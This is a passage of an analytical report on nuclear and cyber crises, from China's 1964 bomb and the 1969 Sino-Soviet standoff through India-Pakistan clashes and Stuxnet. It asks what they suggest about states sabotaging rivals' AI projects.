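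On 15 September 1964, President Lyndon Johnson's advisers decided that letting China test a bomb was better than an "unprovoked" American attack, and the president agreed. They left open an attack if the two countries were already fighting, and approached Moscow once more, without success. Burr and Richelson think Johnson's wish to avoid war with China mattered most, though an election was also weeks away.

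China tested its bomb on 16 October. American analysts had expected it to use plutonium and had wrongly identified Baotou as the source of the plutonium. The bomb used enriched uranium from a plant at Lanzhou, which would have kept running even if a raid had destroyed Baotou. Robert Johnson had thought the Lanzhou plant might never be finished.

This case tests preventive attack rather than the paradox, because China had no nuclear weapons in 1964 and American leaders did not have to fear nuclear retaliation from it. They held back despite overwhelming nuclear superiority because they expected an attack to achieve too little and risk too much. Burdette and Demelash's framework for preventive attacks over AI includes similar considerations.

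This case offers mixed evidence about AI. Washington was not persuaded to act by the prospect of a four- or five-year delay, which is much longer than most analysts expect from sabotaging an AI project. But officials had come to believe that they could live with a Chinese bomb. Kennedy had called it intolerable before anyone had studied the question carefully, and he probably never saw Robert Johnson's analysis. Leaders who fear a rival's superintelligence may not get similar reassurance.

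### The Sino-Soviet crisis of 1969

In 1969 the Soviet Union hinted at attacking China's nuclear sites. The crisis began on Zhenbao, a small uninhabited island in the Ussuri River that both countries claimed. On the night of 1 March about 300 Chinese soldiers hid there in foxholes, and the next morning they ambushed a Soviet border patrol.

Gerson (2010), in *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict*, concludes that Mao Zedong meant the Chinese attack as a deterrent, to show that China would fight back. The Soviet Union had been building up forces along the border and had invaded Czechoslovakia in 1968. The Chinese soldiers had orders to strike quickly, "avoid entanglement" and withdraw.

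Soviet leaders drew the opposite lesson, that a China willing to attack a much stronger opponent was unpredictable. On 15 March Soviet forces apparently started a second battle on the island, using at least 50 tanks and armoured vehicles and about 10,000 artillery rounds. Mao reportedly told his army to stop fighting. Moscow now used military pressure and hints that it might use nuclear weapons to try to force China to negotiate.

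China was in a weak position to resist nuclear pressure. The CIA estimated that it had fewer than ten medium-range missiles and a handful of bombers, which a surprise attack could have destroyed. Mao had said in November 1968 that China was in a sense "still a non-nuclear power".

At first Chinese leaders dismissed the hints. In April Premier Zhou Enlai called Soviet behaviour "an empty show of strength". That changed in August:

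- On 13 August, Soviet troops killed 38 Chinese soldiers in an ambush in Xinjiang, in western China.
- On 18 August, a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked a State Department official what the United States would do if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear installations.
- On 27 August, the director of the CIA told reporters that Moscow had been asking foreign governments about such an attack. China began preparing to evacuate its cities and told people to dig air-raid shelters.

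China agreed to talks a few weeks later, but its leaders then began to fear that the talks were cover for a surprise nuclear attack. They had left Beijing by mid-October, and on 18 October China put its nuclear forces on full alert for the only time. The talks opened that month and ended the nuclear crisis, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Sino Soviet Border Dispute Fact Sheet* (2023), although a settlement took more than a decade.

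China's small arsenal may have made it less safe. Moscow could hope to destroy the arsenal in a limited strike, and had a reason to act before China built more weapons. The arsenal also offered little protection, since most Soviet military specialists did not expect any Chinese weapons to survive a first strike. Declassified papers collected by the National Security Archive show that some American officials thought a Soviet attack possible, though the State Department put the chance well below fifty-fifty.

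But the arsenal did not cause the crisis, since the two governments were already quarrelling over territory and ideology. Gerson finds that nuclear weapons had little apparent influence on China's decision to attack at Zhenbao. There is also no evidence that Moscow seriously considered a nuclear strike. It may have given more thought to bombing China's nuclear sites with conventional weapons, but its main purpose was to get China to negotiate. The arsenal may even have helped China slightly, because Soviet planners could not be certain of destroying every weapon.

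China's army worried Moscow much more. Beijing threatened to answer any attack with a "people's war", a long guerrilla conflict in which Soviet troops would face a population of 700 million. Arkady Shevchenko, a senior Soviet official who later defected, recalled that the Politburo was terrified of a mass Chinese invasion. China, whose nuclear force was vulnerable, was relying on its conventional strength to deter a nuclear attack.

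Neither mechanism of the paradox fits this case, because the nuclear balance was one-sided and China's weapons did not deter the Soviet Union from retaliating with superior firepower. The case is better evidence for Schelling's warning that limited fights can escalate out of control. China planned a single short ambush, but seven months later its leaders had fled their capital. Soviet threats were effective, but they caused far more alarm than Moscow probably intended, and China's frightened government, with its missiles on alert, was more likely to make a fatal mistake.

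An unfinished AI project resembles China's early arsenal in one respect: it may alarm a rival well before it gives its owner any protection.

### Sabotage after the Farewell leak

In 1981 Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB officer whom French intelligence code-named Farewell, began giving France thousands of documents about how the Soviet Union acquired Western technology, often by theft. France shared them with the United States. Because the documents showed what Soviet agents were looking for, American officials could plant faulty versions for them to find.

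The best account of the programme is *The Farewell Dossier*, a 1996 article in the CIA's journal by Gus Weiss, the White House official who proposed it. Weiss wrote that the United States supplied products that would seem genuine at first and fail later. Altered computer chips ended up in Soviet military equipment, flawed turbines in a gas pipeline, and defective plans in chemical plants and a tractor factory.

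Thomas Reed, a former secretary of the US Air Force, wrote in the 2004 memoir *At the Abyss* that sabotaged software caused a huge explosion on a Siberian pipeline in 1982. Weiss's article mentions the turbines but no explosion. A retired KGB officer who had served in the region denied Reed's account and said that the only pipeline blast there that year was a smaller one caused by poor construction. There is good evidence for the sabotage programme, but nobody has published a Soviet record or satellite image that settles whether the explosion Reed described happened.

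By this time both superpowers had missile submarines and hardened silos, so each deterred the other from a nuclear attack. The United States limited the operation by keeping it secret and by tampering only with goods that the Soviet Union sought out. Soviet leaders could hardly have complained in public without admitting to the theft.

This is the only one of the four cases that meets the paradox's main condition, and it is compatible with the low-risk mechanism. The United States damaged a nuclear rival's industry and armed forces, apparently without much fear of war. But Weiss explains the programme as a response to Soviet theft, not as something nuclear stability had made safe. The United States would have had the same motive if neither side had had nuclear weapons.

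The case is also weak evidence about retaliation. Weiss claimed that the Soviet Union never detected the programme. If so, its leaders did not know they had anything to retaliate for, and their restraint does not show that they were afraid. In Korea, by contrast, Washington knew whom it was fighting and chose to keep quiet.

The evidence for Reed's story is too weak to show that sabotage can be misread. In his account, American monitors at first feared that the explosion was a missile launch or a nuclear detonation. If this happened, it would show that a saboteur cannot always control what an operation looks like from outside, even to other parts of its own government.

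### Berlin, Cuba and Mueller's objection

Leaders feared escalation even before both sides had nuclear weapons. In 1948, when the Soviet Union did not yet have an atomic bomb, its forces cut the roads and railways to West Berlin. The American military governor, General Lucius Clay, wanted to send an armed convoy. Washington supplied the city by air instead, so the Soviets would have had to fire first to stop it.

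In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy told his military chiefs that if he attacked Cuba, Moscow might seize Berlin, leaving him no response except nuclear weapons. He chose a naval blockade, which gave Khrushchev time to back down. By then both countries could do each other terrible damage, although the Soviet Union had far fewer missiles that could reach the United States. Kennedy's caution suggests he did not think the fear of nuclear war had made small attacks safe.

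The political scientist John Mueller argues in *The Essential Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons* (1988) that the superpowers would have been about as careful without nuclear weapons. Their leaders remembered the Second World War, which had killed some 50 million people. Both countries had won it and were fairly content with the result. Soviet ideology favoured revolution and subversion over major war. Stalin had also seen how much American industry could produce, since the United States had sent the Soviet Union more than 400,000 trucks. Mueller compares a nuclear war to a jump from the 50th floor and another world war to a jump from the 5th. The higher jump is more frightening, but anyone who finds life even minimally satisfying will avoid both.

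This is also a problem for the paradox, because if nuclear weapons did not prevent a third world war, a stable nuclear balance did not free anyone to fight smaller ones. Moscow's support for guerrillas and uprisings would then be the continuation of a policy older than the bomb. The Korean War supports Mueller's argument. Stalin at least accepted North Korea's invasion of the South when the United States had a vast atomic advantage, and Mueller thinks the war would have gone much the same way without nuclear weapons.

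Mueller's own account of the world wars suggests a reply. The governments that started them thought they could win quickly and avoid a long war of attrition. An attacker with conventional weapons can always hope for a quick victory, but winning on the battlefield does not protect its cities from a nuclear-armed enemy's surviving missiles. Jervis also thought that nuclear weapons made the damage from a major war unusually hard to ignore.

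The 1969 crisis gives this reply some support. Chinese leaders stayed in Beijing through months of deadly border clashes and left when they began to expect a nuclear attack. A threat of conventional bombing might also have frightened them, but they had long been confident of surviving a conventional war. Mueller admits that the question can't be settled for the superpowers, because nobody can rerun the Cold War without nuclear weapons.

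Mueller's argument also depends on the main powers being satisfied with their position. He concedes that "desperate fears" of an imminent, catastrophic loss in an arms race might drive a state towards war, and that nuclear weapons would probably make escalation less likely in that case. In 1988 he considered this a remote possibility. A government that believed a rival was months away from superintelligence might have those fears, and the caution of two contented superpowers would be a poor guide to its behaviour.

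## India and Pakistan from Kargil to May 2025

India and Pakistan have fought each other more than any other two nuclear-armed states. Unlike the contented superpowers in Mueller's account, they both claim the same territory, Kashmir, which a military boundary called the Line of Control has divided since 1972. By the late 1980s, each could probably assemble nuclear weapons at short notice, and both tested them openly in May 1998. *A Quarter Century of Nuclear South Asia* (Yusuf and Zeb, 2026) counts six military crises since then.

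| Crisis | What set it off | India's military response | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kargil, 1999 | Pakistani troops seized Indian-held mountains | Attacks on its own side of the Line of Control | Pakistan withdrew under an American-brokered deal |
| 2001–02 | Attack on India's parliament | Mobilized nearly 800,000 troops but did not attack | India moved its troops back |
| Mumbai, 2008 | Ten gunmen attacked the city; 174 people died | None | Tension faded after about a month |
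| Uri, 2016 | Militants killed 19 soldiers | Said its commandos had raided across the Line of Control | Pakistan denied that any raid had happened |
| Balakot, 2019 | Suicide bomber killed at least 40 paramilitary police | Air strike on undisputed Pakistani territory | Pakistan struck back, then returned a captured pilot |
| May 2025 | Gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam | Missiles and drones against targets across Pakistan, including air bases | Ceasefire after four days |

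### From Kargil to Balakot

In early 1999, Pakistani soldiers crossed the Line of Control near Kargil and took a strip of territory 8 to 12 kilometres deep along a 150-kilometre front, from which they could threaten India's supply routes in Kashmir (Kapur, *India and Pakistan's Unstable Peace*, 2005). Pakistan said the intruders were irregular fighters, but they belonged to an army unit, the Northern Light Infantry. India increased its force in the area from fewer than 10 infantry battalions in May to more than 50 by late July. Its troops attacked uphill, mostly above 15,000 feet, and did not cross the Line of Control to get behind the Pakistani positions, although in 1965 India had answered an attack in Kashmir by widening the war. The fighting at Kargil caused more than 1,000 battle deaths.

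After the attack on its parliament on 13 December 2001, India threatened war and reportedly planned to seize territory across the Line of Control. Pakistan's bases were closer to the border, so its troops were in position first. India called off a commando operation in January 2002. It did not attack in May either, after militants killed 31 people at Kaluchak. In October, it began withdrawing its troops.

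During the stand-off, General Khalid Kidwai, who oversaw Pakistan's nuclear weapons, said Pakistan might use them if India took a large part of its territory, destroyed a large part of its army or air force, strangled its economy, or destabilized it politically. Yusuf and Zeb think Kidwai meant this partly as reassurance, because all four situations are extreme. A planner in Delhi could also have read the list as a guide to what India could safely do.

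India's response to the Mumbai attack of November 2008 is the clearest case of Indian restraint. Pakistan's national security adviser put the chance that India would use force at 50–60%, but India made no nuclear threats and told the United States that it was not planning an attack. Several analysts whom Yusuf and Zeb cite believe that fear of Pakistan's nuclear weapons held India back. If so, the case fits the shield mechanism. But India may also have held back because Pakistan had chosen Indian military sites to hit at once with conventional weapons, and because India was using American pressure to get Pakistan to act against the militants.

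The Mumbai attack also caused a dangerous false alarm. While it was under way, a man claiming to be India's foreign minister telephoned Pakistan's president and threatened war, and Pakistan's military began preparing for an Indian attack. The caller was an al-Qaeda prisoner in a Pakistani jail. It took hours and the help of the US secretary of state to establish that the call was a hoax.

India's restraint ended in September 2016, when it announced that its special forces had raided targets across the Line of Control in response to the Uri attack. Pakistan denied that any raid had happened and took foreign ambassadors to the area to support its claim. The denial spared Pakistan's leaders public pressure to retaliate, as secrecy had spared American leaders during the Korean War. But some Indian officials concluded from Pakistan's inaction that India could carry out such raids again. The United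 States hinted that India had been within its rights.

In February 2019 India went further and bombed a target near Balakot, outside Kashmir. The next day Pakistani aircraft attacked across the Line of Control, shot down an Indian jet and captured the pilot. Indian air defences also shot down an Indian helicopter by mistake. *Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis* (McClafferty, 2026) reports that the two countries had not used air power against each other's territory since 1971.

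### The four days of May 2025

India accused Pakistan of sponsoring the gunmen behind the killings at Pahalgam, in Indian-held Kashmir, on 22 April 2025. A group linked to the Pakistan-based militants Lashkar-e-Taiba claimed the attack and then retracted the claim. Pakistan called the attack a false-flag operation and offered to take part in an investigation, but India refused the offer. India also suspended the Indus Waters Treaty, which divides the basin's rivers between the two countries and had survived every earlier crisis. Pakistan said it would treat any diversion of the water as an act of war.

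The Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025), by the political scientist Christopher Clary, gives a careful early account of the May 2025 fighting. India attacked nine sites early on 7 May. Seven were in or near Kashmir, but the other two were in cities in Punjab, Pakistan's heartland. India said that it had hit only "terrorist infrastructure" and deliberately spared Pakistan's armed forces. It claimed to have killed more than 100 terrorists, while Pakistan reported that 40 civilians had died. Pakistan had expected an attack and had worked to reduce the number of people at likely targets, so the strikes probably did not kill many militants.

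India may have lost several aircraft because it avoided striking Pakistan's forces. In a broader operation, India would have tried to disable Pakistan's air defences first, but that would have killed soldiers and looked like the start of a war. Pakistan claimed to have shot down six Indian jets; according to the Stimson Center account, there is evidence for up to four. The fighting could have ended there, with both sides able to claim success, but Pakistan's leaders apparently decided that they had not done enough to deter India from attacking again.

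Over the next two nights India reported waves of Pakistani drones over its northern and western cities. Pakistan's military denied sending any. India then attacked Pakistani air-defence sites, including a radar in Lahore, and called this a proportionate reply. Pakistanis who believed the denial saw an unprovoked attack, and even those who doubted it could think that hitting Lahore and Karachi, the country's two largest cities, was out of proportion to drones over much smaller Indian cities. Each radar India destroyed also left Pakistan more exposed to a larger attack.

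The heaviest exchange came on the night of 9–10 May. India struck eleven sites, including seven air bases and three radar stations. Pakistan fired short-range ballistic missiles at India, apparently for the first time. Commercial satellite images confirm damage at most of the Pakistani bases, though not enough to disable them. The images show no clear damage from the Pakistani missiles, and India probably intercepted most of those that did not miss.

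It is unclear who began this exchange. India apparently intercepted a Pakistani missile shortly after midnight. McClafferty's chronology says India began attacking Pakistani air bases at 1:40 am Indian time, and Indian officials said Pakistani missiles began arriving at Indian bases at the same time. Neither government could have been sure "whose turn it was", as the Stimson account puts it.

Fewer than 200 people died in the four days, more than 50 of them in shelling and shooting near the Line of Control. Kimball and Liang (2025), in *Ceasefire Halts India, Pakistan Missile Exchange*, call the conflict the worst direct violence between the two countries since Kargil, while McClafferty calls it the most severe confrontation since 1971. Kargil was much bloodier, but India did not attack Pakistan's heartland in 1999. Both sides also limited how they fought in 2025. Neither appears to have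 sent piloted aircraft into the other's airspace, and their ground forces fought only in and around Kashmir.

### Strikes near Pakistan's nuclear command

One of the bases India hit was Nur Khan, in the garrison city of Rawalpindi, and the explosions woke people in the nearby capital. The base shares a military compound with the Strategic Plans Division, which manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons, though the division's offices are more than a kilometre from the base.

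An Indian air marshal stressed to reporters how close the base was to Islamabad. One retired Indian officer told McClafferty that the base's closeness to a nuclear site was "in a sense a message" that India could reach anywhere in Pakistan. Other former officers insisted that India had not meant to threaten nuclear facilities. Pakistan's leaders could still have concluded that India was able to destroy their nuclear command, and this would have given them a reason to act before they lost it. It is not known whether they drew that conclusion. Posen had described a similar danger in Cold War Europe.

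Almost no evidence supports a more alarming story, that India had bombed a nuclear storage site in the Kirana Hills. India's air force denied it, and at least one video said to show the attack came from another conflict.

American officials were worried before the strike on Nur Khan. On 8 May Vice President JD Vance called the conflict "none of our business", but the next day, after new intelligence arrived, he telephoned India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, to warn of a high chance of "dramatic escalation". The call came hours before the air-base strikes, so the strikes cannot have prompted it, although some newspaper reports suggest that they did. The intelligence may have concerned preparations to launch missiles or a change in Pakistan's nuclear forces, but neither is confirmed.

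Early on 10 May Pakistan's military said the prime minister had called a meeting of the National Command Authority, the body that decides on nuclear use. About three hours later the defence minister said no meeting had been scheduled. Between the two statements, the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, seems to have persuaded Pakistan's army chief or foreign minister to accept a ceasefire. The announcement of the meeting may have been a signal to Washington.

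The two armies agreed over an existing hotline that afternoon to stop fighting. President Trump announced the ceasefire first and credited the United States, but India says the agreement was bilateral and denies that an American offer of trade played any part. According to *The May 2025 India-Pakistan Conflict* (Grare, 2025), the fighting resumed within hours before an uneasy truce took hold.

### Kapur's argument that danger protected Pakistan

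Many scholars attribute these crises to the stability-instability paradox. Kapur argues that Snyder's version of it cannot explain them, because Pakistan is both the weaker country and the one that wants to change the border. The two armies are roughly equal near the border at first, but by Kapur's figures India could field about 28 divisions to Pakistan's 21 after six weeks, and could win decisively over some months. If nuclear war were very unlikely, India could safely respond to a Pakistani incursion by invading, so Pakistan would be foolish to attack. Kapur thinks Pakistan is willing to attack because a full-scale Indian invasion might lead to nuclear war, which discourages India from launching one. The danger also attracts foreign governments, which might press India to negotiate over Kashmir.

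Kapur supports this with interviews. Benazir Bhutto, a former prime minister, recalled that senior Pakistani officers were convinced that India "could not resort to conventional war" because Pakistan had nuclear weapons. Jalil Jilani, a foreign ministry official, said that Pakistan's strategy depended on the possibility of a conventional war escalating out of control.

This is unusually direct evidence for the shield mechanism because it shows an attacker counting on the victim's fear. But Kapur conducted the interviews in 2004, years after the decisions, and Bhutto was out of office when the army planned Kargil. Pakistan had also fought India over Kashmir in 1947 and 1965, before either country had nuclear weapons, so the weapons may have made Pakistan bolder but did not give it the motive.

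Kargil provides a partial test of the shield mechanism. India kept its army on its own side of the Line of Control, as the mechanism predicts, at least partly for fear of a nuclear response. If Indian leaders had thought nuclear war practically impossible, we would expect them to have used their larger army wherever it was most effective. Pakistan's nuclear weapons may have protected it from invasion, but India still attacked with everything it needed on its own side of the line and recovered the territory Pakistan had seized. Pakistan's leaders had also expected international support but found themselves isolated.

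Kapur's account also helps explain why India later became bolder. After Kargil, many Indian officials decided that Pakistan had been exaggerating the nuclear danger. One senior officer told Kapur that Pakistan would not use nuclear weapons "until it is half gone". As India's fear declined, Pakistan's nuclear weapons would have deterred it less, and retaliation would have looked safer. The low-risk mechanism may therefore explain India's behaviour in 2025 even if it does not explain Pakistan's in 1999. However, by 2025 India also had drones and long-range missiles that it had lacked in 2019, and Modi had promised voters a tough response to terrorism.

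### Whether nuclear weapons keep the crises small

The political scientists Šumit Ganguly and Devin Hagerty put more weight on how the crises ended, and credit nuclear weapons with keeping them from becoming full-scale wars. Arms Control Wonk (2010) groups this view with other optimistic accounts of nuclear deterrence. India's restraint at Kargil and during the 2001–02 stand-off supports their view.

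Kapur could agree with much of this, since the fear that stops India from invading makes a small Pakistani attack possible. The disagreement is over whether the overall effect of nuclear weapons is good. Kapur calls his position "strategic pessimism" because he thinks nuclear weapons cause more crises and so create more chances for something to go wrong (New Paradigms Forum, *South Asian Stability & Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*). Six crises without a nuclear explosion don't settle the question, because even if each had carried a 10% chance of nuclear war, there would have been a 53% chance of getting through all six.

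Michael Cohen argues that the paradox does explain South Asia, and that leaders can become more cautious after a frightening crisis. He suggests that Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, may have moderated his policy towards India after fearing imminent nuclear war in 2002, much as Khrushchev became more moderate after the Cuban missile crisis. The timing fits, since a promising peace process began in 2003. But Musharraf was also under heavy American pressure to act against militants, and Yusuf and Zeb think the crisis instead reassured Pakistani leaders that their deterrent worked and that Washington would restrain India.

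If fear does make leaders more cautious, it may affect only those who felt it. Musharraf, for example, left office a few months before the Mumbai attack. Arms Control Wonk suggested, based on the Soviet-American case, that the worst crises come in the first fifteen years after rivals acquire nuclear weapons. But India and Pakistan exchanged missiles in May 2025, 27 years after their nuclear tests.

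The two countries also drew different lessons from May 2025. Indian officials believe they showed that India can punish Pakistan without starting a nuclear war, and Modi called this the "new normal". Pakistani officials believe their retaliation restored deterrence. If both governments think they won, each has reason to go further next time. One of McClafferty's interviewees said that the next confrontation "will not start from zero". *One Year After Pahalgam* (Pervaiz, 2026) examines how such rival accounts could affect the next crisis.

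McClafferty interviewed 30 experts, former diplomats and former officers from the two countries. She concludes that the crisis fits the stability-instability paradox, because both sides saw little reason to use nuclear weapons first and believed they could control the escalation. She also found that many Pakistani experts reject this description, because Pakistan's stated policy is to deter conventional attacks by threatening nuclear use, while the paradox implies that such attacks are relatively safe. Their objection is partly about what Pakistan wants India to believe, since a Pakistani official who agreed that there was room for a limited war would be encouraging India to start one.

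Park (2026), in *Nuclear Opportunism and the Strategic Ceiling*, goes further and argues that both governments felt free to fight because they were certain that nuclear weapons would prevent a full-scale war. Park treats American mediation as a result of deterrence, because fear of nuclear war made both sides willing to accept it. This is plausible, but it makes the theory very hard to disprove, since Park can count both the fighting and its end as support. Vance's warning also suggests that American officials did not trust nuclear weapons to prevent a full-scale war without American help.

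### What carries over to AI rivals

Kapur's explanation depends on a weak state that would fear invasion if it had no nuclear weapons. It does not apply easily to the United States and China, because neither could realistically invade the other's homeland even without nuclear weapons. A saboteur in their position would have to fear counter-sabotage, which a nuclear arsenal does much less to prevent. The comparison works better for a state far behind in both AI and conventional strength. Russia is closer to Pakistan's position in this respect.

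The dispute over Kashmir has no deadline. India could forgo a military response to the 2008 Mumbai attack without losing territory or much of its military advantage. But a government that expected its rival to have superintelligence within months might think it would lose everything by waiting.

The Indian and Pakistani armies regard Kashmir as a place where they can fight without starting a general war. They have exchanged fire across the Line of Control for decades, and everyone recognizes crossing it as an escalation. AI rivals have no similar place to fight. A missile strike on a data centre in Virginia or Inner Mongolia would hit undisputed national territory, so the conflict would begin at a level of escalation that India and Pakistan reached only after twenty years of crises. Hacking might serve as a lower level of conflict, but it has no visible boundary like the Line of Control.

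Militant groups have let Pakistan deny responsibility for attacks, and a government could use criminal hackers or hired agents against a rival's AI projects in a similar way. Denial has protected Pakistan less over time. In 2025 India released little evidence linking Pakistan to the group it blamed for the Pahalgam attack, but most foreign governments accepted its conclusion because of Pakistan's long record of supporting militants. A state with a reputation for sabotage might likewise be blamed for an accident at a data centre. Militants also have their own aims and may attack when their sponsor would prefer calm. Malicious software doesn't pose that risk, although it can spread beyond its target.

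Pakistan's denial of its drone attacks applies more directly to AI sabotage. The denial made India's reply look like a fresh attack to the Pakistani public. If a government secretly damaged a rival's data centre and the rival retaliated openly, the saboteur's own citizens might see only the retaliation and demand a response. Hiding the first attack can therefore escalate a conflict when the retaliation is public, although secrecy can calm one when both sides keep quiet, as they did over Korea.

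India and Pakistan share a border, and a missile can cross it in minutes. In 2022 India accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan, and McClafferty notes that Pakistan could have mistaken such an accident for an attack had it happened during the 2025 fighting. American and Chinese leaders would usually have longer to assess a missile launched from the other's homeland, but distance would give them no extra time against sabotage by people or software already inside a data centre.

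The largest difference between these crises and one between AI rivals may be the lack of a mediator. American officials helped to end most of the crises between India and Pakistan, and Pakistani leaders planned on their help. In 2025 Rubio passed messages between the two governments, which were barely speaking, and this gave each a way to stop without appearing to give in. If the United States were one of the rivals, no other country would have as much influence over both sides as it had over India and Pakistan. Washington and Beijing would need reliable hotlines of their own, and leaders willing to answer them. According to Indian officials, Pakistan's director of military operations first called his Indian counterpart at 9:15 on the morning of 10 May 2025 but did not get through until 1:15 in the afternoon.

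## The record of cyberattacks and covert sabotage

Stuxnet, a piece of malicious software, is the best-documented case of states secretly sabotaging another state's strategic technology. The United States and Israel used it against Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. They feared what Iran's programme would produce and wanted to slow it without starting a war, much as a government might with a rival's AI project. But Iran had no nuclear weapons, so the case is not a test of the stability-instability paradox.

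### Stuxnet's effect on Iran

Van Dine describes Stuxnet's goal as slowing or halting uranium enrichment, which a plant does by spinning uranium gas in thousands of centrifuges. An early version was apparently active by late 2007. According to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013), this version could damage many centrifuges without breaking enough to make the operators suspicious, and it hid the attack from their monitoring system.

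Up to 10% of the centrifuges at Natanz might fail in normal operation, but *Clandestine Distortion and Sanctions* (Vićić, Davis and Mehta, 2025) puts the actual rate at perhaps more than 20%. The Iranians could not tell whether the cause was bad parts, bad engineering or sabotage. They shut down large blocks of machines for a time and fired some of their scientists. One participant in the sabotage operation later said the failures were meant to "make them feel they were stupid".

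The best measure of the damage comes from international inspectors, who regularly counted the centrifuges. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, used the inspectors' reports to estimate that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, more than a tenth of the 8,692 it had installed. Yet production of enriched uranium rose significantly over the same months and stayed at the higher level. It might have risen further without the sabotage, since the plant was producing far less than its designers intended and was using more uranium gas for each unit of output. Albright and colleagues could not rule out an ordinary cause for the replacements, such as a badly made batch.

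The attackers had programmed Stuxnet to delete itself in 2012, but before then a coding error let it spread to computers outside Iran, and security experts in Belarus found it. In November 2010 Iran's president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, admitted that software had caused problems in "a limited number of our centrifuges". Iran did not respond with military force. Its hackers had previously concentrated on dissidents, but after Stuxnet the country rushed to build up its cyber forces and later disrupted American banks, as Healey and Jervis (2020) recount in *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability*.

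Iran retaliated with missiles after its nuclear sites were bombed in June 2025, but not after Stuxnet. Iran had no nuclear weapons in either case, so the nuclear balance cannot explain the difference. The bombing was public, killed people and did much more damage, whereas Iranian leaders could play down Stuxnet. The method of attack probably mattered a great deal, although Iran also had many more missiles in 2025 than in 2010.

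### Spying, preparation and damage between nuclear powers

Hackers who enter a rival's network may want to copy information, prepare for a future attack or cause damage immediately. Much of the known hacking between nuclear-armed states is spying. In 2008, for example, Russian spies got into classified American military networks.

The clearest example of preparation for sabotage is Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored hacking group that Microsoft exposed in 2023. In February 2024, American cybersecurity agencies and several allied governments announced that the group had entered the networks of American communications, energy, transport and water organizations, and had kept access to some of them for at least five years. The group's choice of targets did not fit ordinary spying, so the agencies concluded that it was preparing to disrupt physical equipment in a crisis or war.

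China publicly denied responsibility. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Chinese officials had indirectly acknowledged the intrusions at a private meeting in Geneva, and that the Americans present took this as a warning about Taiwan.

The United States has reportedly made similar preparations. In June 2019 The New York Times reported that American hackers had placed potentially crippling software inside Russia's electricity system. President Trump called the story untrue, but officials had told the newspaper that they had no national security concerns about its publication, which suggests they did not mind Moscow reading it. No public evidence shows that either China or the United States has used this kind of access to cut off the other's power or water.

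Deliberate damage between nuclear powers has been more limited. American operators disrupted a Russian "troll farm" that had interfered in American elections. North Korea wrecked computers at Sony Pictures, and its WannaCry software later disrupted Britain's health service. Russia's NotPetya software, aimed at Ukraine, damaged computer systems around the world, including those of American companies. None of these attacks led to military retaliation. North Korea could not reliably strike the United States or Britain with nuclear weapons at the time, so only the cases between Russia and the United States clearly involve mutual nuclear deterrence.

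The closest parallel to Stuxnet against a nuclear-armed state is the American effort to make North Korean missile tests fail, known as "left-of-launch" operations. North Korea continued its programme and did not retaliate. As with the Farewell operation against the Soviet Union, the lack of retaliation means little unless the country's leaders knew about the sabotage.

A victim often cannot tell what an intruder intends, because access gained for spying may also allow sabotage. A government may enter a rival's networks only to learn about attacks against itself, but the rival may see this as preparation for an attack. Similarly, an AI company could mistake a foreign government's monitoring of a project's progress for preparation to destroy the project.

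### What the incident data show about retaliation

Brandon Valeriano and Benjamin Jensen's *The Myth of the Cyber Offense* (2019) covers 272 publicly known cyber operations between rival states from 2000 to 2016. About a third of them (89) led to a cyber response within a year. For 54 of these, the response was a low-level action such as defacing a website. The other 35, or 13% of the total, led to a more serious cyber response.

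Valeriano and Jensen found in earlier work with Ryan Maness that rivals usually respond to minor incidents in kind and try to stop the intrusion rather than outdo the attacker. Healey and Jervis, who consider themselves pessimists about cyber conflict, agree that no state had answered another's cyberattack with armed force when they wrote.

These figures probably understate retaliation, because some of it is secret. In 2018 President Trump reportedly gave the CIA more freedom to attack Iranian infrastructure and to leak stolen Iranian and Russian documents. A later Iranian or Russian hack might have been a reprisal, but researchers would have recorded it as a new attack. Most of the known operations also did little harm, so they offer little guidance on how a government would respond to sabotage that set back its most important AI project by six months.

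Counting responses to individual attacks can also miss a gradual rise in hostility. Healey and Jervis point out that the main American military cyber command had about 25 people in 1998, more than 900 in 2011 and 6,200 in 2018. Some of that growth reflects the spread of computers, but governments also began to take more risks with familiar methods. In 2008, Chinese hackers broke into both main American presidential campaigns and only collected information. In 2016, Russian hackers used similar access to publish private emails and influence the election. Attacks can grow bolder even when retaliation is rare, since attackers who suffer few consequences have little reason to stop.

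### Explanations for the restraint

Lindsay and Gartzke, in *Coercion through Cyberspace*, apply the stability-instability paradox to hacking. They argue that fear of retaliation deters the most harmful cyberattacks, so states turn to smaller ones. The retaliation could be conventional or economic, so the argument does not depend on nuclear weapons. States also want to preserve the networks on which their own economies depend.

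Erica and Shawn Lonergan put more emphasis on the weakness of hacking tools. In work that Healey and Jervis summarize, and later in the book *Escalation Dynamics in Cyberspace*, they argue that hacking is a poor way to escalate. A government may need months to gain access to a target, and may not have it when a crisis begins. The effects are uncertain and often small, and using a tool can reveal the flaw it exploits, which the victim then fixes. The victim also has few suitable military responses to an attack that destroyed nothing visible. Gartzke likewise argues in *The Myth of Cyberwar* that hacking alone cannot conquer territory and usually cannot force a government to change its policy.

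These explanations lead to different predictions about the effects of better hacking tools. If weak tools limit cyber conflict, AI that finds vulnerabilities quickly and works reliably could remove much of that limit. If states hold back because they fear retaliation, they should avoid the worst attacks even when they can carry them out.

Governments may also use hacking to avoid a more dangerous choice. In June 2019, after Iran shot down an American drone, President Trump called off air strikes that might have killed about 150 people. He allowed American hackers to disrupt Iranian computer systems instead, and Iran did not respond violently. In this case hacking replaced an open attack. Evidence for the paradox would have to show states attacking when they would otherwise have done nothing.

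### Whether nuclear weapons add to the restraint

Iran's behaviour in 2010 and 2019 shows that cyberattacks can remain limited without mutual nuclear deterrence. Nuclear weapons may still help to prevent the most serious attacks. Russian hackers cut off electricity in parts of Ukraine in two winters, but they have not caused a blackout in the United States, although they have entered its energy networks. Fear of nuclear escalation could explain the difference, but so could American conventional and economic power, or the fact that Russia was already fighting in Ukraine when it attacked the grid there.

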